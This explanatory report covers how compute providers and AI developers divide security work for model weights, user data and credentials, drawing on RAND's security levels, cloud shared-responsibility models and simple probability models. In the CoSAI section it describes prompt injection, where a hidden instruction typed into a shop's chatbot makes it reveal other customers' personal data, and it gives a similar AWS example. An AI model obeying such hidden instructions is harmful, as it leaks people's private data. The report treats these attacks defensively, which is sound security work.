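# How Compute Providers and AI Developers Share Responsibility for Information Security

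## What is being protected, and who has their hands on it?

Companies that build advanced AI models often do not own the computers they use. The AI developer writes the training code, trains the model and offers it to users, while a compute provider supplies the data centres, servers and networks. A leading model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes the practice of renting them to the upfront cost of data centres and to economies of scale. Keeping a model secret therefore depends on both organisations, whose security efforts Heim and colleagues regard as complementary.

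### Developers and their providers

Hyperscalers are the few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Some providers also sell managed model hosting, which means they run a developer's finished model and charge their own customers for access. AWS does this with Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock platform (Fortune, 2026). Google and Meta run their models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues count such in-house operations as compute providers too, because a large company could otherwise avoid a rule on providers by calling its usage internal.

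One developer can involve many of these companies. Anthropic's share-offering documents commit it to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even for capacity it never uses, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. In November 2026 the analyst Nick Patience put Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $895 billion, the largest of them with Google, SpaceX and Amazon. The smaller suppliers may change, because Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that nobody has found. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans data centres of its own.

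Outsiders cannot compile the full list of suppliers from Anthropic's prospectus alone. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found that Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, appears only in its own filings. The size of a supply contract also does not show whether a given site will hold model weights, users' conversations or neither.

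### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they contain the product of nearly everything expensive about a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief who runs a stolen copy also escapes all of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The thief still needs some chips and a description of the model's structure, though the weights may reveal that structure. But the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block.

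Training code and algorithmic ideas are much less bulky than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, points out that some of the field's most valuable ideas could leak through casual talk at a party. Ideas are also kept in more places, such as laptops, design documents, chat channels and people's memories. A stolen weights file gives the thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. These differences affect how the two companies divide the work of protection, because the weights of a model on a rented cluster are mostly on the provider's machines, while the ideas are largely in the developer's offices and its employees' heads.

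Training data often comes from public web pages or commercial sellers, so others may have access to the same raw material, but the developer's methods of cleaning and selecting it can be valuable secrets. User data, including prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers, may contain medical, legal or business secrets, and a leak harms people outside both companies.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system. They are as valuable as what they open, which may be every other asset. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even the least capable attackers could feasibly exploit exposed credentials. Long-lived credentials, which can keep working long after a leak, are also common. Lars Kamp of the cloud-monitoring company Datadog cites his company's finding that 46 percent of organisations still had unmanaged users with them.

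An intruder could steal a model, tamper with it, or shut it down. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility that an attack on a widely deployed model could halt dozens of critical services across a country. The best-known scale of AI security, however, concerns theft.

### Attackers and the five security levels

RAND sorted attacks on model weights into five classes according to the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack a system at each level should withstand.

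| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Rough resources for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
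| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | State-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
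| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus decades of state infrastructure | The most capable states, in a handful of operations |

Each budget covers a single operation. A state that has already paid for interception equipment and a stock of undisclosed software flaws can reuse them at little extra cost, so the budgets understate the resources available for an SL4 or SL5 attack. The levels are cumulative, and the upper ones also require redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

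RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attack, but for SL5 it asks only that someone could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 it judged SL5 to be out of reach for the time being. RAND based the scale on a review of known attacks and on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Nobody has measured how well the higher levels hold, so they are best read as informed estimates.

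The table has no separate row for provider insiders, meaning employees, contractors or executives of the compute provider who can reach machines holding the developer's assets. RAND treats insiders as people within the AI organisation, and its catalogue of attack methods lists vendors with access to information under supply-chain attacks.

RAND has extended the scale since 2024 without redefining it. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the attacker classes and the five levels, relabeled the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5, and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target its weights than its algorithmic insights.

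### From the training cluster to the user

When a developer trains a model on a rented cluster, the weights may be spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and they change with every step. At intervals the software saves a full copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. The developer's engineers who operate the run can reach these copies, as can any of its researchers with the right permissions. The provider's technicians can open a server or pull out a drive, and its administrators may be able to reach the host software and the network remotely. Whether any of them would obtain readable weights depends on the encryption and the kind of rental.

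The finished weights are normally encrypted in storage, so a thief needs both the file and the key. The developer decides which of its employees and programs may use the key, but if the provider also runs the key-management service, some of the provider's staff maintain both the storage and the system that holds the key. Researchers make further copies to fine-tune or test the model, and other employees use it internally. RAND treats research and internal use as separate environments that need protection, and warns that a single poorly guarded copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence.

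To serve users, the developer copies the weights over the network to inference servers in several regions. These machines produce the model's answers. Encryption can protect the weights in transit, but each server then decrypts them and loads them into chip memory, because chips ordinarily compute on unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing is meant to reduce this exposure by shielding data from the machine's operator during processing. Users' prompts reach the same servers.

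At this stage the number of people near the weights grows quickly. Every region has its own technicians, guards and maintenance contractors, and every additional provider brings another set of administrators. Under managed model hosting, the provider's engineers also run the serving software. RAND also considers on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, so that customer's staff are near the weights too.

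RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Either way, a count of authorised users would leave out technicians who have no permission to read the weights but have physical access to the server that holds them.

### The layers of the stack

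Engineers describe the equipment and software beneath a model as a stack. From the bottom up, its layers are roughly these:

- The building, its power supply and its staff. Locks, guards and visitor logs determine who can stand next to a server.
- The server, its chips and its firmware. Firmware is built-in code that starts a component before the main software loads, so malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Small hardware can do damage here too: RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.
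- The network, which connects chips to one another, servers to storage, and the data centre to the outside world.
- The virtual machine or container. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Several tenants, as the industry calls customers on a provider's infrastructure, can then share the hardware. A container is a lighter partition between programs that use the same operating system.
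- The operating system, which manages files, memory and devices for the programs above it.
- The application, which here means the training code or the software that passes users' requests to the model.
- Accounts and keys, which determine what each person or program may do.

Whoever controls a lower layer usually has some power over the layers above it. For example, whoever runs an ordinary hypervisor can inspect the memory of the virtual machines on it. Tenant isolation, the barriers that stop one tenant from seeing or affecting another, therefore depends heavily on the hypervisor and the network. A customer can avoid depending on the provider's hypervisor by renting bare metal, a whole physical server on which the customer controls the operating system and everything above it. The provider still owns the building, the hardware and the network.

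Accounts and keys come last in the list, but they matter at every layer because administrators log in to each one. An intruder with the right administrator's password may not need to break the hypervisor or enter the building.

### Where "shared responsibility" comes from

Cloud companies were dividing responsibility for securing this stack well before today's AI industry existed. Kamp dates the first published shared responsibility model to May 2011, when AWS used it to clear up confusion among companies moving to the cloud about who had to secure what. That October, C.J. Moses, the deputy head of information security at AWS, told a conference in Washington that "everything from the hypervisor down is my problem", according to Route Fifty's *How NASA lab, Amazon share security responsibilities in the cloud* (2011). Moses's superior, Stephen Schmidt, gave much the same account in May 2012,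 extending AWS's share down to the concrete of the data centre. Schmidt also mentioned having no access to those data centres because his job gave him no regular reason to be there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Web Services Security Chief Explains The Shared Responsibility of Public Cloud* (2012).

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* currently makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the host operating system and virtualisation layer, and customers responsible for security "in" the cloud, including their data and applications. This division partly reflects providers' self-interest. Rich (2024), in *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, argues that a breach across most of a provider's tenants could destroy its business, so providers had a strong reason to secure everything below what Rich calls the waterline, while they could blame customers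 for mistakes above it. The position of the waterline depends on the product. A customer who rents a virtual machine from AWS must patch its operating system, but AWS patches the operating system for customers who use its managed database.

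## Which security tasks fall to the provider and which to the developer?

The division of security tasks between provider and customer depends on the kind of rental, and an AI developer may use several kinds at once. The table below shows who handles ten tasks under four arrangements. Cloud companies write their responsibility models mainly for businesses that use AI rather than train it, so those responsibility models barely cover some tasks, such as storing weights. For these tasks, the table extends the usual principle that whoever runs a layer secures it. A contract can also divide a task differently. Output limits, in the last row, cap how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them.

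| Task | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed model hosting | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Staff vetting | Each company, for its own staff | Each company, for its own staff | Each company, but more of the provider's staff work near the weights | Developer, including its contractors |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer |
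| Network separation | Provider keeps customers apart; developer sets firewalls on its servers | Provider keeps customers apart, partly through the hypervisor; developer sets firewall rules | Provider | Developer |
| Patching | Provider up to the firmware; developer from the operating system up | Provider up to the hypervisor; developer from the guest operating system up | Provider, except for flaws in what the developer supplied | Developer |
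| Account control | Provider runs the rental console; developer runs accounts on the servers | Provider builds the identity system; developer sets permissions | Provider, for the accounts that hold the model; its customers, for their own users | Developer |
| Encryption keys | Developer | Developer sets the rules; provider often runs the key service | Provider's systems can use the keys | Developer |
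| Logging | Provider for the building and hardware; developer for the rest | Provider also records host and account activity; developer must collect and read its own logs | Provider | Developer |
| Weight storage | Developer, on the provider's drives | Developer, often in the provider's storage service | Provider holds a working copy; developer keeps the original | Developer |
| Output limits | Developer in software; provider in network hardware | Developer in software; provider in network hardware | Provider | Developer |

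### Why tasks change hands

The provider is responsible for physical access and firmware under every kind of rental, because a developer cannot post guards in the provider's building or choose the parts in its servers. AWS calls physical and environmental controls "inherited", meaning that the customer gets them entirely from AWS. On bare-metal servers, no hypervisor separates the customer's software from the hardware, so a malicious customer may be able to alter the firmware. The provider therefore has to check or reinstall the firmware before renting the server to anyone else.

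The provider and the developer each vet their own staff, so a developer relies on the provider to screen the technicians who replace failed drives. AWS divides staff training the same way, training its own employees and leaving customers to train theirs.

When a developer moves from bare metal to virtual machines, the provider adds a hypervisor and must patch it and keep the virtual machines isolated from each other. The developer has less to patch but loses control of the host. Virtual machines also tend to come with other cloud services, such as identity checks, key management, storage and activity logs. The developer may have to build these itself on bare metal, but in a cloud the provider supplies them and the developer chooses the settings. The entries for accounts, keys and logs are therefore more mixed in the second column, although the developer still decides who may do what.

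Managed model hosting shifts far more security tasks to the provider. AWS's *Data protection* describes how its Bedrock platform handles models that other companies have built. In each region, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each AI developer and copies the developer's software into it. Bedrock's own team owns and operates these accounts. The developer cannot enter them, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects customers' data from the developer, but the developer must rely on AWS to tell it who has accessed its model there.

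The same transfer happens, less obviously, with encryption keys. A Bedrock customer that customises a model can encrypt the customised version with its own key, but AWS then creates a grant that lets Bedrock use that key. The customer retains some control over when the key may be used, although it cannot withhold the key from the provider's systems while they are running the model.

A developer with its own data centre takes on all ten tasks. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* warns that organisations in this position often leave some responsibilities unmet because they lack resources, and presents the cloud as the solution. Microsoft sells cloud services, and its warning fits a small company better than a developer that can spend billions on a site. The last column lists only "Developer", but a developer that owns a data centre still depends on chip makers, builders and maintenance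 firms. At SL3, RAND wants an AI organisation to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

### What the cloud companies publish

AWS recognises two kinds of control besides the inherited ones. Some belong to the customer alone, such as keeping data within particular security zones. AWS calls the others, such as patching, configuration and staff training, "shared", meaning that each company separately does its own version of the task in its own layer.

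AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts customers into five scopes by how much of the model they own. An employee who uses a public chatbot is in scope 1, and a company that trains a model from scratch is in scope 5. AWS advises companies in scopes 4 and 5 to give a model the same sensitivity classification as the most sensitive data in its training set, and to let only people cleared for that data run it. The scopes don't account for who runs the servers, so a developer on bare metal and a developer using a managed training service are both in scope 5, although their duties differ in most rows of the table above.

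In May 2026, AWS added an AI Security Framework with three layers: infrastructure, identity and data, and the AI application. It matches AWS products to each layer and to each stage of a project. This helps customers decide which products to turn on, but it is less useful for deciding who is responsible for a failure.

Microsoft divides security duties for AI into three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer connects it to users and data, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Microsoft says these duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". It assigns protection of the model's weights to the platform layer, so it does most of that work on its hosted services. According to a separate Microsoft guide, a company that brings its own model to rented infrastructure has to secure the model, data and applications itself. Under every arrangement,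 customers remain responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management. Microsoft advises most businesses to start with finished products such as Copilot, which leave them the least to secure, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise.

Google Cloud divides security work similarly. Customers do most of it when they rent infrastructure, and Google does most of it when it supplies finished software. Google always secures the underlying network and infrastructure, and customers are always responsible for their access policies and data. Google attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and concedes that customers struggle to keep up as products change. It also calls incident management an "often overlooked" area in which the two sides' duties are hard to define.

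Google calls its approach "shared fate", meaning that the provider does its own part and also helps customers do theirs. It offers ready-made configurations with its recommended settings already on, tools that check for mistakes, and a programme through which customers can show security data to the insurers Munich Re and Allianz and ask for a quote. Secure defaults are an improvement because they benefit even customers who don't read the documentation. However, the name overstates how much Google shares the customer's risk, since the insurers, not Google, quote for that risk, and Google still asks customers to verify that they are meeting their own security responsibilities.

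### One accountable party for each activity

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project, and the contributors to its responsibility model include Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, according to CoSAI (2026). The model itself, CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), appeared on 26 May. CoSAI remarked in it that AWS had not yet published a shared responsibility model for AI. It has five layers:

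- AI Business and Usage, which covers an organisation's decisions about using AI and its compliance with the rules of its industry.
- AI Information, which covers data and who may use it.
- AI Application, the software that connects a model to users, databases and tools.
- AI Platform, the machines and services that run models.
- AI Model Provider, which covers the training, testing and documentation of the model. CoSAI's "model provider" is the AI developer.

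The framework places compute providers almost entirely in the platform layer. A single entry in that layer, "AI Compute Infrastructure", covers the building, the firmware and the hypervisor. The cloud provider is accountable for all three, with support from the AI developer. The framework therefore divides tasks between these two companies less finely than AWS already did in 2011. It gives more detail about companies that buy AI and build products with it.

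CoSAI's governing principle is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps". It relies on a distinction from project management between the accountable party, who answers for the result, and one or more responsible parties, who do the work.

CoSAI illustrates the principle with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Suppose someone types such an instruction into a shop's chatbot, and the chatbot replies with other customers' personal details from a connected database. The AI developer is accountable for how readily the model follows such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for isolating tenants' processes, which limits how far the damage can spread. The company that wrote the chatbot is accountable for checking inputs and for the data access controls that should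 have kept the model away from the personal details. The shop is accountable for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot could use, and planning for incidents.

CoSAI wants to prevent the argument that usually follows a security incident, in which the AI developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model. Naming an owner for each control beforehand makes it harder to shift blame, because an investigator can check the isolation, the input filter and the data rules separately and knows whom to contact about each.

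AWS's May framework contains a similar example, with a hidden instruction to reveal every credit card number. AWS describes ten successive checks, from verifying the user's identity to raising an alarm about odd database queries, and explains how each would work, which CoSAI mostly does not do. But AWS supplies the products behind all ten checks and the customer has to buy and configure them, so a leak could result from a faulty product, a wrong setting, or both. Responsibility for prompt injection also overlaps at Microsoft, which makes customers accountable for mitigating the risk but builds filters for malicious inputs into its hosted services.

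CoSAI's own tables are hard to reconcile with its rule of one accountable party. The table for operating models marks many entries "Shared". For rented infrastructure, it gives the customer full accountability for the platform layer but marks the same layer as provider-managed. A table of evidence names both the cloud provider and the AI developer as accountable for the platform layer. These entries could fit the rule if each layer contains many activities, each with one owner. That would not explain CoSAI's treatment of highly autonomous AI agents, where it explicitly says that the agent framework supplier and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. CoSAI treats that supplier as a separate party from the cloud provider. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that agents need a different kind of model, one that specifies who can stop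 an agent and who pays for its mistakes.

#### Access control

The difficulty is clearest in access control. CoSAI makes the customer accountable for identity and access management and the cloud provider responsible for it. When an AI developer rents compute, the developer is the customer. It might list twelve engineers who may read a checkpoint, and the provider's identity system would check each request against that list. A flaw in the system could let an outsider in even if the list is correct, and even a flawless system would admit the developer's whole research department if the developer carelessly added it to the list. The model provides no further check, because AI models have no access control of their own, as AWS points out.

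The rule still works if the activity is split, with the provider accountable for the mechanism and the developer for the permissions. This split is sensible and makes it easier to assign blame afterwards. But the outcome that matters is that no unauthorised person reads the weights, and either nobody is accountable for that or the developer is, despite being unable to inspect the provider's mechanism.

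Some security tasks also require both companies. Suppose an engineer's account starts downloading checkpoints at 3 a.m. from a new country. The provider may notice the unusual connection first, but only the developer knows whether the engineer is travelling. The companies need an agreed way to pass on the warning and someone with authority to suspend the account while they investigate. Making one company accountable is useful here, as long as the contract also obliges the other to supply the information. Such a rule is better for assigning blame and follow-up work than for describing how the two companies prevent a theft.

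CoSAI does not specify who is responsible for stolen model weights. It includes model theft in a sample chatbot prompt that asks for the "primary risk owner", but leaves the answer to whoever uses the prompt.

### RAND's measures, sorted by who can carry them out

RAND's report is much more specific about weights than any of the cloud companies' responsibility models. But it addressed its measures to AI organisations and left the roles of other actors to later work, so its lists do not show which measures a developer could carry out on rented machines. The next table sorts twelve of the measures on that basis. The sorting is a judgement and assumes that the developer rents bare metal or virtual machines.

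| Level | Provider can do it | Developer can do it | Only both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Guard the data centre and admit only authorised people | Keep weights on servers and never on laptops; require hardware security keys from staff who handle them | None in this sample |
| SL3 | Sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, for example monthly | Let staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying | Keep weights on machines that no other customer shares |
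| SL4 | Ban electronic devices near the weights | Vet investors and others with influence over the company | Limit output in hardware; use confidential computing |
| SL5 | Supervise everyone who enters | None in this sample | Cut the weight store off from every other network |

RAND accepts a standard cloud provider's data centre as meeting its physical requirements for SL1 and SL2, the two lowest security levels. A developer aiming for either level can therefore rent space there and concentrate on its own laptops, accounts and staff.

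Starting at SL3, RAND asks for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS's separate government cloud, and rules out machines shared with other organisations. The provider has to offer such machines, and the developer has to pay for them and keep its own less secure programs off them. RAND also wants the AI organisation or a high-end security firm to handle physical security, instead of the building's owner. A provider that leases space in someone else's data centre could therefore fail that requirement even if it has secured its own servers properly.

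A developer can limit a server's output on its own at SL3, but at SL4 it needs the provider's help. One of RAND's options for SL3 is a server that lets researchers run code on the weights but releases no more than, say, 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to copy. A developer could build such a limit in software on rented machines. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, because the attackers may know of many undisclosed flaws. The limit must then be built into a physical device that the provider installs on its network and the developer designs its work around. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

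Confidential computing, another SL4 measure, requires the provider to install and configure suitable hardware and the developer to adapt its software and check the attestation. RAND warns that SL4 may require changes to how companies set up data centres. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for weights outside production use and strict limits on who may supply the hardware, conditions that a developer cannot impose on a data centre it shares with other customers.

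Each level includes all the measures below it, so the developer's work does not shrink as the level rises. But a growing share of the new work depends on what the provider has built, and a developer that promises SL4 without an agreement on hardware cannot keep that promise alone.

### One model at two providers

A hypothetical developer trains a model on bare metal at a neocloud and then sells access to it through a hyperscaler's managed service. The serving half of this example follows the arrangements that AWS publishes for Bedrock.

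| Task | Training at the neocloud | Serving at the hyperscaler | Where a gap is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Neocloud | Hyperscaler | The neocloud may lease its space and depend on the landlord's guards |
| Staff vetting | Neocloud and developer | Hyperscaler and developer | The two providers may screen staff to different standards |
| Firmware | Neocloud | Hyperscaler | An earlier tenant may have altered a server at the neocloud |
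| Network separation | Neocloud, plus the developer's firewalls | Hyperscaler | The developer cannot inspect the neocloud's storage and management networks |
| Patching | Neocloud up to the firmware, developer above it | Hyperscaler | The developer may fix its serving software while the hyperscaler still runs an older copy |
| Account control | Developer on the servers, neocloud for the console | Hyperscaler, and its customers for their users | A departed engineer may keep a login to the neocloud's console |
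| Encryption keys | Developer | Hyperscaler's systems can use them | Someone has to pass a key or a readable copy across at the handover |
| Logging | Neocloud and developer | Hyperscaler | No company can read all the logs |
| Weight storage | Developer, on the neocloud's drives | Hyperscaler | Old checkpoints may remain at the neocloud after training ends |
| Output limits | Developer, or neocloud in hardware | Hyperscaler | Large legitimate transfers during training make a strict limit hard to set |

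Several of these gaps arise when the developer copies the finished weights from the neocloud to the hyperscaler, perhaps through its own storage. Neither provider's usual duties cover the whole transfer, so the developer has to encrypt the files in transit, confirm that they arrived unaltered, and remove the copies it no longer needs. It can delete its checkpoints at the neocloud, but only the neocloud can wipe or destroy a failed drive that a technician has already removed.

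Whoever serves a model must also watch for customers who misuse it, a task the table omits. A developer would do this itself on its own service. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock, and that AWS carries out the review. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to these two models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and that its staff may read whatever a classifier flags. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS shares none of the traffic it keeps with Anthropic or OpenAI.

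The division of tasks has already changed at least once. Earlier AWS documentation described a setting, required for some models, that let AWS share customers' data with the models' developers. AWS still accepts the setting but no longer shares any data under it. This gives customers more privacy, but it also means that Anthropic, which knows its model's weak points best, cannot see what Bedrock customers type. Someone extracting the model's abilities through many small batches of questions, half on Bedrock and half on Anthropic's own service, might not look suspicious to either company.

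Customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are a further exception. According to AWS, they have zero data retention until the end of 2026, so AWS has no stored traffic from them to check later. Here too the two companies share responsibility, with Anthropic managing eligibility for zero retention on its models and AWS applying the result.

Suppose a copy of the weights appears online. The neocloud has its visitor records and hardware history, the developer has the logs from its training servers, and the hyperscaler has the logs from the accounts where it runs the model. Each provider could truthfully report finding nothing wrong in its own records. Under CoSAI's rule, one party should be accountable for the investigation. The developer is the obvious choice because only it has a contract with both providers, but it can search their records only if those contracts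 allow it.

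## Why can't one side's security make up for the other's?

Heim and colleagues describe the security efforts of providers and developers as "not substitutive but rather complementary", because a provider's protections could prove ineffective if the developer is careless. They add that developers who share a provider all benefit from its large spending on security, which gives them a baseline that many could not reach alone. Combined with adequate spending by the developer, they think this baseline is probably enough against opportunistic attackers, though not against well-resourced and persistent experts.

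Heim and colleagues argue for complementarity in one short paragraph, without a model or data. Economies of scale do little to support the argument. They explain why a developer should leave guards and firmware to a company that can spread the cost over many customers, but that would be sensible even if each side's security efforts could fully replace the other's. Whether one side's efforts can replace the other's depends on what an attacker has to get past.

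### Two formulas

Duties are complementary if better work by one side makes the other side's work more valuable, and substitutable if it makes the other side's work less needed. To tell which case applies, let p be the chance that an attack succeeds through the provider and d the chance that one succeeds through the developer, and assume for now that these events are independent.

If the thief can use either route, the weights stay safe only if both companies hold out, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Suppose instead that the thief must beat one layer of the provider's security and one of the developer's, with probabilities p and d. The weights are then lost only if both layers fail, so the chance that they stay safe is 1 − pd. The table shows how much the developer gains in each case by cutting its failure rate from 0.10 to 0.05.

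| What the thief needs | Provider's failure rate (p) | Chance of staying safe at d = 0.10 | At d = 0.05 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 4.5 |
| Either route | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 2.5 |
| Both layers | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Both layers | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 2.5 |

If a thief can succeed through either the developer or the provider, an improvement in the developer's security is worth more when the provider's security is good, so the two sides' efforts are complements. If the thief must beat both layers, the same improvement is worth five times as much with the bad provider as with the good one, so the efforts are substitutes. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially the same two formulas for a company that hires a specialist to help protect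 its systems, and calls the first case "parallel" and the second "serial".

The formulas also show that complementarity can be weak. If the provider cuts its failure rate from 0.10 to 0.01, the developer's gain from halving its own rises only from 4.5 points to 4.95. When both companies are fairly careful, the value of each one's work depends little on what the other does. It matters more that the provider's failure rate limits how secure the developer can be. Even with d at zero, a developer would have only a 0.90 chance of keeping its weights if the thief could go through a provider with p at 0.10, and no further spending of its own would raise that figure. If the thief had to breach both companies, a developer with d at zero would be safe however bad its provider was.

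### Which attacks fit which formula

A provider insider who controls the host of an ordinary virtual machine can read the model's weights from its memory while the model runs. The developer may have vetted its staff and given each of them a hardware security key, but neither precaution stops this insider. Unless the weights are encrypted during processing, an attacker can steal them through either the provider or the developer.

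Likewise, a provider's security can't make up for a stolen developer credential. The thief logs in as an engineer who has permission to read a checkpoint, and the provider's identity system correctly accepts the login. Even excellent guards and a strong hypervisor don't help, because the thief doesn't need to enter the building or break out of a virtual machine.

A technician who walks out with a drive of encrypted weights has beaten the provider's physical security but still needs the key to decrypt them. If the physical security and the key protection each have a 10% chance of failing, multiplying the two gives the thief a 1% chance of success. This holds only if the developer keeps the key where the technician's colleagues cannot reach it, which may not be the case if the provider also runs the key service.

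Companies can sometimes add a second layer of defense to a route of attack that had only one. A limit on outgoing data, built into the provider's network hardware, would be another obstacle for a thief with a stolen login. So would an alarm about an unusual download, if somebody responds to it. According to Hui and colleagues, Target's security supplier apparently detected the 2013 theft of the retailer's customer records and alerted Target, which failed to act.

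A real system has some attack routes that require breaching only one layer and others that require breaching two. Imagine a system with a 0.05 chance of theft by a provider insider, a 0.05 chance of theft through a developer's login, and a 0.01 chance of theft of both a disk and its key. If the three are independent, the chance of staying safe is about 0.893. Eliminating the disk attack would raise it only to about 0.903, while eliminating the insider attack would raise it to about 0.94. The single-layer routes therefore account for most of the risk, and Heim and colleagues are right about those routes.

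### When both layers share a weakness

Multiplying p by d is valid only if the two layers fail for unrelated reasons, and often they don't. The provider and the developer may use the same operating system or remote-access product, so one undisclosed flaw would let an attacker through both. An engineer may reuse a password across both, or the developer may use one login service for its own servers and for the provider's console.

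Even a small chance of a shared flaw can greatly increase the risk that two layers of security both fail. If each layer fails independently with a probability of 10 percent, the combined risk is 1 percent. Adding a 2 percent chance of a flaw that opens both layers raises the risk to about 3 percent. If the same stolen credential always opens both, the risk is 10 percent and the second layer adds nothing. RAND calls for eight independent layers at SL5, and the protection they provide depends heavily on that independence. Eight independent layers that each fail 10 percent of the time would let through one attack in a hundred million, but if a single administrator's account controls all eight, an attacker only needs to steal that account.

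When either route is enough for the thief, overlap between the routes lowers the overall chance of theft instead of raising it. Two independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance of working give the thief a 19 percent chance of success, while two routes that always succeed or fail together give 10 percent. This helps little in practice, since a shared password or product is likely to make each route easier to attack.

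The most important software that tenants share is the hypervisor. In an ordinary network, an intruder usually has to move from machine to machine to reach a target they can't attack directly. Kamhoua, Kwiat and colleagues (2014) point out in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Security and Interdependency in a Public Cloud* that a shared hypervisor removes those intermediate steps. An attacker who takes over one tenant's virtual machine and then the hypervisor can reach every other virtual machine on it. Any tool that a provider connects to all its customers creates a similar danger. Hui and colleagues cite a 2013 attack in South Korea that spread through a security company's system for distributing patches.

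### Who has a reason to pay for security?

So far p and d have been fixed numbers, but companies choose how much to spend on lowering them, and each company decides based on its own losses. Economists first studied this problem for public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays. They usually assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules, one in which the smallest contribution determines the result and one in which the largest does.

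Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems and explains them with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of its builders, the rule is total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest part, the rule is weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot.

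All three have counterparts in rented computing. If a thief studies both companies and attacks only the easier one, the problem is weakest-link, a harsher version of the either-route formula. At p = d = 0.10, a developer that halves d alone gains nothing, because the thief goes through the provider. The stolen disk is close to best shot, since either unbreakable encryption or perfect control of the drives would be enough. An attempt to knock a service offline with junk traffic is a case of total effort if the attacker has to exhaust the network capacity of both companies.

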